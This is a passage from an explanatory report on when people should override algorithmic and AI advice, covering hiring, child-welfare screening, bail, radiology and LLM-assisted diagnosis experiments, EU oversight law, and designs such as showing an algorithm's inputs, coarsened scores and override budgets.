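| Fair AI | 474 | No remaining bias against men | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals made little use of either AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the grades, but those who had an AI earned no more than those who didn't.

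Although the AIs had only a weak influence, they still changed how the groups fared. The fair AI removed a bias against men, while the generic AI turned that bias into one against women. An organisation whose staff largely ignore a biased system could therefore still end up with biased decisions.

Before the professionals made their choices, Gaudeul and colleagues asked them which kinds of applicant they favoured. These preferences affected the choices by about the same amount in all three groups. The data therefore support a more limited claim than the researchers' conclusion that people overrode the fair AI to favour the applicants they preferred.

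In an invented example, one recruiter prefers women and, without an AI, picks the woman in 60% of pairs, while a colleague with no preference does so in 50%. Suppose an AI that recommends the man in every pair lowers both figures by 5 points, to 55% and 45%. The first recruiter overrides the AI more often than her colleague does, and her overrides fit her preference. But the gap between them is still 10 points, so being able to override the AI has made her neither more nor less biased.

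The researchers had considered the danger that prejudiced people might use an unbiased prediction as a baseline and adjust it more precisely to suit themselves, but they found no sign of this. The result also suggests, however, that a fair recommendation won't displace the reviewer's own preferences. The Commission's EU Policy Lab, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, since the professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one.

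### Why hiding group membership can fail

The fair AI was fair in a common sense, because it did not know the applicants' gender or nationality. If such a system decides alone, two people who differ only in gender get the same result. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows mathematically why this equal treatment can fail when a person makes the final decision. The person can still see who belongs to which group, and a prediction that ignores groups contains no information to correct a false belief about them.

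Suppose a recruiter thinks that men average 60 points on a maths test and women 50, when both in fact average 56. She therefore expects an overall average of 55. A gender-blind algorithm reports that people with this applicant's education and age average 56, so she raises both estimates by one point, to 61 and 51. Her estimates are slightly better on average, but the gap between them is still 10 points.

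An algorithm that uses gender would instead report 56 for men and 56 for women. If the recruiter trusted it completely, the gap would disappear. If she gave its figure and her own belief equal weight, she would estimate 58 for men and 53 for women, and the gap would halve. In general, if she gives the algorithm's figure a weight *w*,

gap with a gender-blind algorithm = believed gap,

gap with a gender-aware algorithm = (1 − *w*) × believed gap + *w* × true gap.

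The first equation holds here because the groups are the same size and she is equally unsure about both, so the overall average moves her two estimates by the same amount. The lesson would not apply to an algorithm whose data exaggerated the difference between the groups. It also would not apply to a recruiter who knows that women do equally well but dislikes hiring them, because better information about women's scores would not change her mind.

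Gillis and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to estimate test-takers' maths scores from their age, gender and education. Participants also saw the average score of similar test-takers. Some saw an average that combined men and women, while others saw a separate average for each gender. Although women had done better on the test, participants who saw combined averages rated them lower than men overall. Those who saw separate averages rated men and women about the same.

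The researchers call these results preliminary, and their cause differs somewhat from the one in the model. Participants misjudged how education and age related to maths scores for each gender, and these errors added up to a lower average for women, even though participants did not generally rate a woman below a man of the same age and education. Separate averages helped here too, but the experiment is weaker evidence about people who hold an openly false belief about a group.

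The argument may explain why the Commission's fair AI did not remove the nationality bias, since the AI gave participants no information about how Germans and Italians had performed. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same AI also withheld gender, and the gender bias disappeared.

### Child-welfare screeners who narrowed the gap

People can also make a biased algorithm's results fairer. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse and neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, using public records to predict whether the county will remove a child from home within two years.

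For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs and show wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) worked out what the scores should have been to test whether the screeners followed the tool blindly. The screeners had changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, so they must have been relying on other information about the family.

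Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of the county's decisions and interviewed screeners. If the county had followed the tool alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the screeners deciding, the difference was 9 points. The screeners said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the tool could not take into account. They also knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not include.

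These overrides reduced a disparity because the Allegheny County screeners treated the two groups more equally than the algorithm did. In Kentucky, the algorithm's recommendations were more equal than people's decisions, so overrides increased a disparity.

The 20-point gap is simulated, because the county never let the tool decide alone. A smaller gap does not show that the screeners chose the right families. If they left out Black children who were in danger, the figures would look fairer while those children came to harm. Checking the screeners' choices against later removals would help only partly, because officials also decide removals, and removal is more likely once the county has begun to investigate. The study of the faulty scores is an important complement because it shows that screeners' overrides responded to errors in the tool and did not simply offset its effect on one group.

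### When people override too little

In a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, people made biased choices because they accepted advice they should have rejected. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers controlled how strongly the AI favoured one racial group, and the white and non-white candidates being compared had equally good résumés.

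Without an AI, or with a neutral one, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. The recommendations influenced even some participants who thought they were poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

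The 90% looks hard to reconcile with the Commission's 55%, but the two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Commission experiment | Washington experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Recruitment and banking professionals | People recruited online |
| Applicants | Differed in up to six visible traits | The main candidates were equally qualified |
| Advice | A grade for each trait and an overall grade | Recommended candidates |
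| What the figure measures | How often people chose the better-graded applicant, when the grades were two steps apart | How often people favoured the group the AI favoured, at its highest |

The most important difference is probably what people had to weigh against the advice. Someone choosing between two equally good résumés has no obvious reason to reject a recommendation. The Commission's professionals could see differences in age, education, income and interview scores, and had just written down which of these they cared about. An applicant with a better grade might well have had a worse interview.

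The form of the advice may matter too. The Washington participants saw which candidates the AI recommended, while the Commission's participants saw grades and had to turn them into a choice. In Kentucky, judges could already hear a defendant's risk level, but many became more lenient only after the law attached a recommendation to it. Albright estimates that the recommendation, apart from any new information about risk, increased the use of lenient bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the threshold.

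Expertise is another possible explanation, since professional forecasters in earlier research gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did. The Commission's warning about discrimination is a less likely explanation. If the warning had put people off the generic AI, they should have followed the fair AI more, but they did not. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

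The agreement figures also exaggerate how often people deferred. In a choice between two applicants, someone who follows the advice in a tenth of cases and tosses a coin in the rest will agree with it 55% of the time. Someone who follows it in four-fifths of cases will agree 90% of the time. If the advice always favours the same group, the first person gives that group 55% of the places, 10 points more than the other group gets, and the second gives it 90%, which is 80 points more. Routinely ignoring advice protects applicants from a biased system but leaves them exposed to the reviewer's own bias when the system is fair.

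## What happens when doctors can overrule a diagnostic system?

Medical researchers can give doctors past cases, choose at random which doctors see a diagnostic system's advice, and run the system alone on the same cases. They can then compare the doctors who had advice with those who had none, and with the system. This comes close to repeating the same decision with and without advice, which a court cannot do with a bail hearing.

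### Radiologists, X-rays and patient histories

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, and others with an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. The AI, a neural network called CheXpert, used only the X-ray, so the clinical history gave radiologists information that the AI lacked.

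Most of these conditions have no definitive test, and doctors tend to order the tests that do exist only after a radiologist has raised a concern. To get around this selective labels problem, the researchers compared every answer with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with experts.

By that standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. A statistical formula that combined the AI's estimate with a radiologist's own reached 0.88, so each estimate contained information the other lacked. Seeing the clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the experts' opinion. Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own 18% closer to the AI's and added 4% to the time they spent on each case, but on average it made no significant difference to their accuracy.

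On average, the AI's gains and losses cancelled out. It helped when it gave a condition a very low probability, and when the radiologist would otherwise have been unsure. It did harm when its estimate was in the middle of the range, and when the radiologist was already confident that the patient did not have the condition.

Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues show that a radiologist who made only this mistake would still gain, though less than she could have, because every change she made would be in the right direction.

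### Counting the same evidence twice

The researchers' explanation is that radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in other patients. The odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The AI then flags the X-ray, and its flags are also six times as common in patients with pneumonia. If the AI has picked up only the same shadow, the flag adds no information and the probability is still 40%. A radiologist who treats the flag as separate evidence multiplies by six again, gets odds of 36 to 9, and concludes that the probability is 80%.

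For another patient, 80% could be correct. If the AI detected an unrelated sign that the radiologist overlooked, the second multiplication is justified.

The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight. In the model that best fitted their answers,

log odds with the AI = 0.26 × log(AI's evidence, counted as independent) + 0.88 × own log odds.

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both their own evidence and the AI's, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. In the example, a weight of 0.26 turns the second multiplication by 6 into one by about 1.6. If the radiologist keeps her own evidence at full weight, she ends up at about 52%, which is too high for the patient with one shadow and too low for the patient with two separate signs. Telling her to trust the AI more would improve her answer for the second patient and make it worse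 for the first.

Double counting can even push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees an obvious shadow on an X-ray, and the AI gives the patient a 30% chance of pneumonia. If the AI usually gives such X-rays 60%, its estimate should make the radiologist less confident that the patient has pneumonia, even though 30% is three times the average. In the experiment, radiologists who saw estimates between 20% and 60% raised their own on average, when correct use of the AI would have lowered them.

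This explanation is less certain than the finding that the AI brought no average gain, which comes from random assignment. The explanation relies on a statistical model that the researchers did not register in advance, although the model reproduces the pattern of gains and losses better than the alternatives they tried. The AI also gave only probabilities, which made it hard to tell whether it had reacted to the same shadow.

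### A language model that outscored the doctors using it

A radiologist receives an AI's estimate whether or not she wants it, while a doctor using a chatbot has to decide whether to ask, what to ask and what to do with the answer.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, and the researchers had left out very simple and extremely rare ones. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. All of the doctors could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

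Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 gave those with it a median score of 76% and those without it 74%. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a margin of error from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

That last figure gets most of the attention, but it is the least certain. It is based on 18 answers, from three runs of the model on each of the six cases, and the model's estimated lead over doctors working without it could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined the instructions they gave the model. The grading gave no points for missing items, so a model that fills in every box has an advantage over a busy doctor for reasons that have little to do with diagnosis.

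Still, the doctors' scores barely rose, even though they had access to GPT-4, which could have raised them. All 22 doctors in the GPT-4 group whose transcripts survived had used it, so lack of use was not the reason. Goh and colleagues suggest that training doctors to write prompts might help. Doctors may also have stuck with their first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

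GPT-4 did help doctors in a similar trial, which tested decisions about managing a patient's care rather than diagnosis. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomised 92 doctors and gave them five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review that covers both trials.

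### Has the gap closed?

Newer trials find clearer benefits for doctors, but the doctors still do worse than the systems they can consult.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries on multiple-choice questions. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, the doctor saw the choice made by CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook before answering and shows the passages it relied on, and could then change the answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so part of the rise may come from a second look at the question.

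From the published counts, we can calculate that CORA alone would have been right on 644 of the same 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either the doctors or CORA had it would have been right on 94.0%.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since extended) used harder and more realistic cases, 100 in all, taken from electronic messages in which general doctors asked specialists for advice. In April 2026, 101 American doctors each wrote management plans for six of these cases: two with ordinary references, two with a chat window to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The doctors wrote better plans when they could use AI, but the gains were modest, and even with AI they scored below many AI systems working alone.

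The scores in the table use different scales, so they can be compared across a row but not down a column.

| | Doctors alone | System alone | Doctors with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (Agarwal and colleagues) | Most below the AI | Better than 78% of radiologists | No average gain |
| Written diagnostic cases (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
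| Requests to specialists (Wu and colleagues) | Lowest | Highest for leading models | In between |

Lack of practice with chatbots is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In Goh and colleagues' trial, 14 of the 50 doctors had used a language model at most once. In the 2026 trial, 47 of the 101 doctors said they used AI daily or frequently, and the gap remained.

A system that scores better than doctors can still be unsafe to follow blindly. Following a system's recommendations exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of Wu and colleagues' cases, depending on the system, mostly because it had left out something important. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases.

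### Rejecting advice, not asking, and asking badly

Doctors can miss a model's correct suggestions without overriding it. Suppose a model could make 100 useful suggestions about a clinic's patients in a week. Doctors never consult it about the patients who account for 30 of them. When they do consult it, they leave out facts it needed for another 20. They see the remaining 50 and dismiss 15, so the clinic gets 35 of the 100. Someone auditing only the overrides would find the 15 dismissals and conclude that doctors accept 70% of the model's good advice.

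The dermatology experiment isolates the last of these losses, because every doctor saw CORA's answer without having to ask for it. On 171 occasions, a doctor had answered wrongly and CORA was right. The doctor switched to the right answer 110 times and stayed wrong 61 times. On 48 occasions, the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer 31 times. Overriding CORA therefore kept 31 answers right and left 61 wrong, so the overrides did not meet the break-even condition. The doctors gained a lot from the system, but they would have gained more by always copying it.

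Wu and colleagues' trial shows the other losses. Only 72 of the 101 doctors appear in the records of chats with GPT-5.4, and those 72 sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Doctors scored higher when they used AI, but they chose when to use it, so the difference may partly reflect which doctors used it and for which cases. Sending more messages was not associated with better plans. That is weak evidence against the idea that doctors only need to chat for longer, but it does not show whether they asked the right things.

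The doctors left many appropriate recommendations from the chats out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to them, their plans would have scored higher than either their own work or GPT-5.4's answers in those chats. The two could be combined because a management plan is a list. Final diagnoses can't be merged this way when the doctor's is pneumonia and the model's is heart failure.

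Doctors may omit a recommendation without rejecting it, though, because they skimmed past it or thought it too obvious to write down. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader often counted an action as missing if a plan implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, where a doctor might well do more than the plan mentions. Some of the gap between doctors and models is therefore probably due to how fully they write out their plans.

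### When the system is wrong

Doctors who accept more good advice may also accept more bad advice. In the dermatology experiment, doctors' acceptance of CORA's advice depended heavily on whether they thought its sources supported its answer.

| | Doctor thought a source supported CORA | Doctor thought no source supported CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
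| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The sources a diagnostic system cites are supposed to let doctors check its answers. This check worked almost perfectly when the sources looked unconvincing, but when they looked convincing, doctors gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suspect that passages about the right disease or drug misled the doctors without establishing the point at issue.

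The numbers are small, and the experiment did not randomize the quality of the sources. Doctors rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have judged them more generously. The difference between 35% and 92% probably overstates the effect of the sources themselves.

CORA's mistakes arose naturally, but other researchers have planted mistakes, which lets them choose how often doctors encounter one. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered participants' accuracy, even though they had been trained in AI literacy. They also cite earlier work in which wrong advice from automated systems led clinicians to reverse correct decisions.

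Such experiments measure how doctors react to bad advice, but not whether a system does more harm than good in ordinary use, which also depends on how often it is wrong. In the dermatology experiment, doctors were right 70.8% of the time alone, adopted 64% of correct advice when they were wrong, and gave in to 35% of wrong advice when they were right. Suppose their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If the system is right 87.5% of the time, its advice would raise their accuracy by about 13 points. If researchers plant errors in half of the cases, the same doctors would lose about 3 points. The advice stops helping when the system's accuracy falls to roughly 57%. A hospital whose system is far more accurate than that overall could still have a serious problem in one specialty, or with one kind of patient, where the system does much worse.

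### Combining diagnoses by a fixed rule

If doctors and models make different mistakes but doctors use advice poorly, a formula might combine their answers better than doctors do. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They took 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors and prompted five language models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, to list the five most likely diagnoses for each case.

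The researchers' rule gives each diagnosis on a list points equal to the list-maker's weight divided by the diagnosis's position. They set the weights by accuracy on one fifth of the cases and tested the rule on the rest. Suppose a doctor has a weight of 1 and a model has a weight of 1.2. The doctor lists a blood clot in the lung, then pneumonia. The model lists heart failure, then a blood clot in the lung. The clot earns 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 points, heart failure 1.2 and pneumonia 0.5. The clot ranks first overall, even though the model, which has more weight, ranked it second.

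Four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor, but adding a single doctor's list improved every model's results. The models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In roughly a third of those cases, an individual doctor listed it, most often in first place. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they seldom ranked the same wrong diagnosis first, so the correct diagnosis tended to collect more points when their lists were combined. Models shared wrong answers with each other more often than with doctors, as they did in the experiments on fake photographs and AI supervision.

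The doctors had made their lists without seeing the models', so they could not abandon a correct diagnosis because of a model's list or dismiss a correct one that a model had listed. The formula that combined radiologists' estimates with CheXpert's also worked because it used estimates the radiologists had made without the AI.

It is unclear how much a doctor would add to a current model. The improvement was smallest for the best of the five models, and all five are now old. A stronger model leaves fewer mistakes to correct. The platform also chose cases for their teaching value, which may have excluded many routine ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect.

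### Two years of scans in a hospital system

In clinical practice, doctors' willingness to overrule a system changes as they use it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system gradually introduced an approved AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first and 12% by the second year. When the AI found no clot, they agreed 97% of the time.

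The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned when the AI was right, as the players in the kitchen game gradually did with the correct tip. It could also mean that they stopped checking. By the end, each radiologist was reading nearly twice as many scans a month, which would make checking harder. Patients' death rate did not change, which is reassuring, but the death rate is only a rough measure of whether radiologists overruled the right flags.

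Averages also hide large differences between doctors. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients differed greatly, these radiologists cannot all have been using the AI well.

### What written cases leave out

Most comparisons between doctors and language models use written cases, which give the models an advantage. Whoever wrote the case has already interviewed and examined the patient, decided which findings matter and left out most of the rest. For example, a man's persistent cough might be a reaction to the pigeons he keeps. If the written case mentions the pigeons, a model trained on thousands of medical texts will probably connect them to the cough. In a clinic, the pigeons come up only if somebody asks. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn that their result does not support letting a model diagnose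 patients without a doctor.

Wu and colleagues' cases are closer to practice because they began as real requests for advice and kept some of the gaps and distractions such requests contain. But specialists added details where a case had too little information to judge. When the researchers changed details that should not have affected the recommendations, every model performed worse.

Written cases also remove the best reason for allowing overrides, which is that the doctor may know something about the patient that the model does not. Both read the same text, so the doctor can add only general experience. A doctor at the bedside can also notice that a patient is short of breath or seems confused, so the models' lead over doctors is likely to be smaller in a clinic than on paper. Doctors would not necessarily use advice better there, though. The radiologists who had the clinical history knew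 things the AI did not, and they still gained nothing on average from seeing its estimates.

A chatbot in the clinic would not necessarily make different mistakes from the doctor's either, because it depends on what she has asked, noticed and typed in. If she never asks about pigeons, neither diagnosis will take them into account, and the chatbot's agreement will make her more confident in the wrong one.

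## Which rules and designs allow good overrides and limit bad ones?

European law requires organisations to let people overrule certain algorithms and includes a warning about trusting the algorithms too much, but it contains little about overrides that make decisions worse. An organisation that wants to reduce those overrides while keeping the good ones has to do so itself, through the advice it shows reviewers, the limits it sets and the records it keeps.

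### What European law requires of a reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a loan is a typical example. The right doesn't apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

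Whether the EU's rule applies depends largely on what counts as a decision based "solely" on automated processing. Guidance from EU data protection authorities says that human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, so a clerk who approves whatever the computer recommends doesn't qualify. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

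Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, the European Commission's online copy of the text, lists what the people overseeing such a system must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, which means following an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong;
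- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

The organisation using the system must assign this work to people with suitable competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, Article 14 also requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

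The list includes automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so a recruiter who understood a system well could meet every requirement and still reject most of its correct recommendations. Training might prevent some bad overrides, and discrimination law applies to overrides as it does to other decisions. But neither Article 14 nor Article 22 requires anyone to measure whether overrides improve decisions, and without measurement a discriminatory pattern is hard to notice.

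The GDPR's rule already applies, but the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

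### Doubts about oversight, and reasons to keep it

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, has questioned the assumptions behind such rules. Its TechDispatch report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve flawed assumptions about oversight. One is that people and machines work better together, but on average they did not in the pooled experiments. Another is that reviewers have suitable ways to override a system. At Kenwood High School, security staff cancelled the false gun alert, but the cancellation never reached the principal. A third is that reviewers have "fitting intentions", but in the Commission's experiment, recruiters' preferences for certain groups affected their choices as much with an AI as without one.

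The paper defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did not meet that standard, however carefully they read the files. The paper also borrows Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator can take the blame for a failure and protect the system's reputation.

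Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, it argues, the promise of oversight can legitimise a flawed system. For example, when critics object to a tool that makes serious errors, the agency can reply that an official will have the final say. The tool then goes into use with its errors uncorrected, and the official becomes responsible for catching them. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before submitting both for democratic approval.

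This is a good argument against relying on a reviewer whose performance nobody has tested, but a weaker one for removing the reviewer, because there are three reasons to keep people in charge of at least some decisions.

The first reason is contestability. Someone who loses a benefit should be able to explain what the file gets wrong to a person who can act on the explanation. An appeal after the decision can serve this purpose, so not every case needs a reviewer. The second reason is responsibility, because an official can answer to a court or a parliament for a decision and an algorithm cannot. But an official can fairly be held responsible only if they had enough time and information to decide differently. Finally, some facts, like the professor's broken leg, are not in any dataset. Allegheny County's screeners noticed that families did not fit their scores, even though they did not know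 that a technical fault had made the scores wrong.

### Showing which facts the algorithm used

A reviewer with private information should depart from an algorithm where that information matters and follow it elsewhere. People tend not to make this distinction. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people adjust an algorithm's forecast by about the same proportion whether or not they know something it lacks:

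final forecast = *w* × algorithm's forecast + (1 − *w*) × own forecast,

where the weight *w* hardly changes from case to case.

Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 units of each of two products, while the manager expects 140 of each. For the first product, the manager has only a hunch, and 100 is right. For the second, the manager knows about a promotion missing from the algorithm's data, and 140 is right. If the manager gives the two predictions equal weight, both forecasts are 120 and both are wrong by 20. Giving the algorithm more weight would improve the first forecast but make the second worse.

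In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Giving its advice the same weight for every product raised their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which facts the algorithm had used reduced errors by 25%, even though they could not see how it combined those facts. In a third, encouraging people to stop averaging their predictions with the algorithm's, and to depart from it only because of information that only they had, reduced errors by 34%.

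This design is among the most promising because it helps people tell good overrides from bad ones, rather than just changing how often they override. It might also reduce the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists. But a list of inputs is much less informative when the input is an image. The participants were forecasting sales, and a judge may find it harder than they did to separate a fact from an impression.

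An organisation can build the distinction into the question it asks. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for their own forecast with asking them how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it lacks. The paper proves, in a simplified model, that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors. The manager in the example would give an adjustment of "zero" for the first product and "plus 40" for the second.

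### Giving reviewers less detail

Giving people less information can also help if they misuse the detail. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan specialists to approve or refuse simplified versions of real applications. Some saw no AI advice, some saw an AI's score as a percentage, and others saw only whether the score was above a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%.

The line at 50% produced the best decisions. Specialists who saw it were 4 percentage points more accurate and decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score. They were also 6 points more accurate than those without AI.

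A less precise score can help a loan officer who gives the AI too little weight. She might refuse an applicant whose score indicates a 58% chance of repaying, although approval is the better bet. If she sees only "above 50%", she cannot tell this applicant from one at 90%. The typical applicant above 50% looks safe to her, so she approves both.

The line has to reflect how serious each of the two mistakes is, as a court's threshold for detention does. It belonged at 50% here because participants earned the same bonus for approving a good loan as for refusing a bad one.

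The important limitation is that these specialists knew nothing useful that the AI did not, so nearly every override was a mistake. But an officer who has just learned that an applicant lost his job needs to know whether the applicant's score was 51% or 95%, because the news should change a decision based on a score of 51% more readily. The experiment shows how to limit bad overrides, but it could not measure how many good ones the cruder signal would prevent.

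### Warnings about uncertainty and bias

A designer can warn reviewers that a score is uncertain, for example by showing a range instead of a single number. Two equally good models often disagree about the same person, so a single number looks more definite than it is. A range would show reviewers where their own knowledge might matter most, but it could also let them choose whichever end they preferred.

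The closest evidence comes from *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), a study of 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The researchers built two similarly accurate models that scored applicants from 1 to 10 and gave different scores to 73% of them. They randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw, and did not show the officers any measure of uncertainty. When officers saw the higher of the two scores, an applicant's chance of admission rose by 0.42 percentage points, an effect that chance could easily explain.

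The officers therefore did not simply pass the models' arbitrary differences on to applicants. But the study could not rule out an effect of about one percentage point, which would be a quarter of the roughly 4% admission rate among applicants on whom the models disagreed. It also cannot show whether officers sensibly discounted small differences or paid little attention to scores at all. If they paid little attention, a warning about uncertainty would have had little to correct.

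Fairness explanations are warnings about a system's bias against particular groups. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested one on 48 members of the public who made simulated parole decisions. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates was 27 points when participants decided alone, 17 when they saw an AI recommendation, and 11 when they also saw a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. Each participant decided cases under all three conditions.

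Most of that fall is probably an artefact of the unequal numbers of cases. Participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. The researchers counted a gap in either direction as bias, and small samples produce larger gaps by chance. With only four candidates from each group, getting three right in one group and two in the other makes a gap of 25 points. Unbiased people who were right 60% of the time, roughly the accuracy in this study, would have average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions, respectively. Daish and colleagues report a simulation that found no significant problem with the unequal numbers, but these gaps suggest there was one.

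The charts did not change overall accuracy, and participants found the system harder to use with them. Because the recommendations and the bias figures were both artificial, the experiment also provides little evidence about warnings that contain real information. These results give an agency no good reason to adopt such charts.

### Limiting who can override, and how often

If reviewers override too much, an organisation can give them a fixed number of overrides. A reviewer who has only a few left should save them for cases where they will do the most good. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out the best strategy mathematically. A caseworker with *k* overrides left should use one only if

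gain from overriding now ≥ value of future cases with *k* overrides − value of future cases with *k* − 1.

For example, suppose a caseworker can use one override in the next two days. Each day there is a 50% chance that an override would help someone, and when it would, the average gain is 10 points. Saving the override for tomorrow is worth 5 points on average, so she should use it today only for a gain of at least 5. If a few cases would bring very large gains, such as getting someone out of danger, she should hold out for a larger gain.

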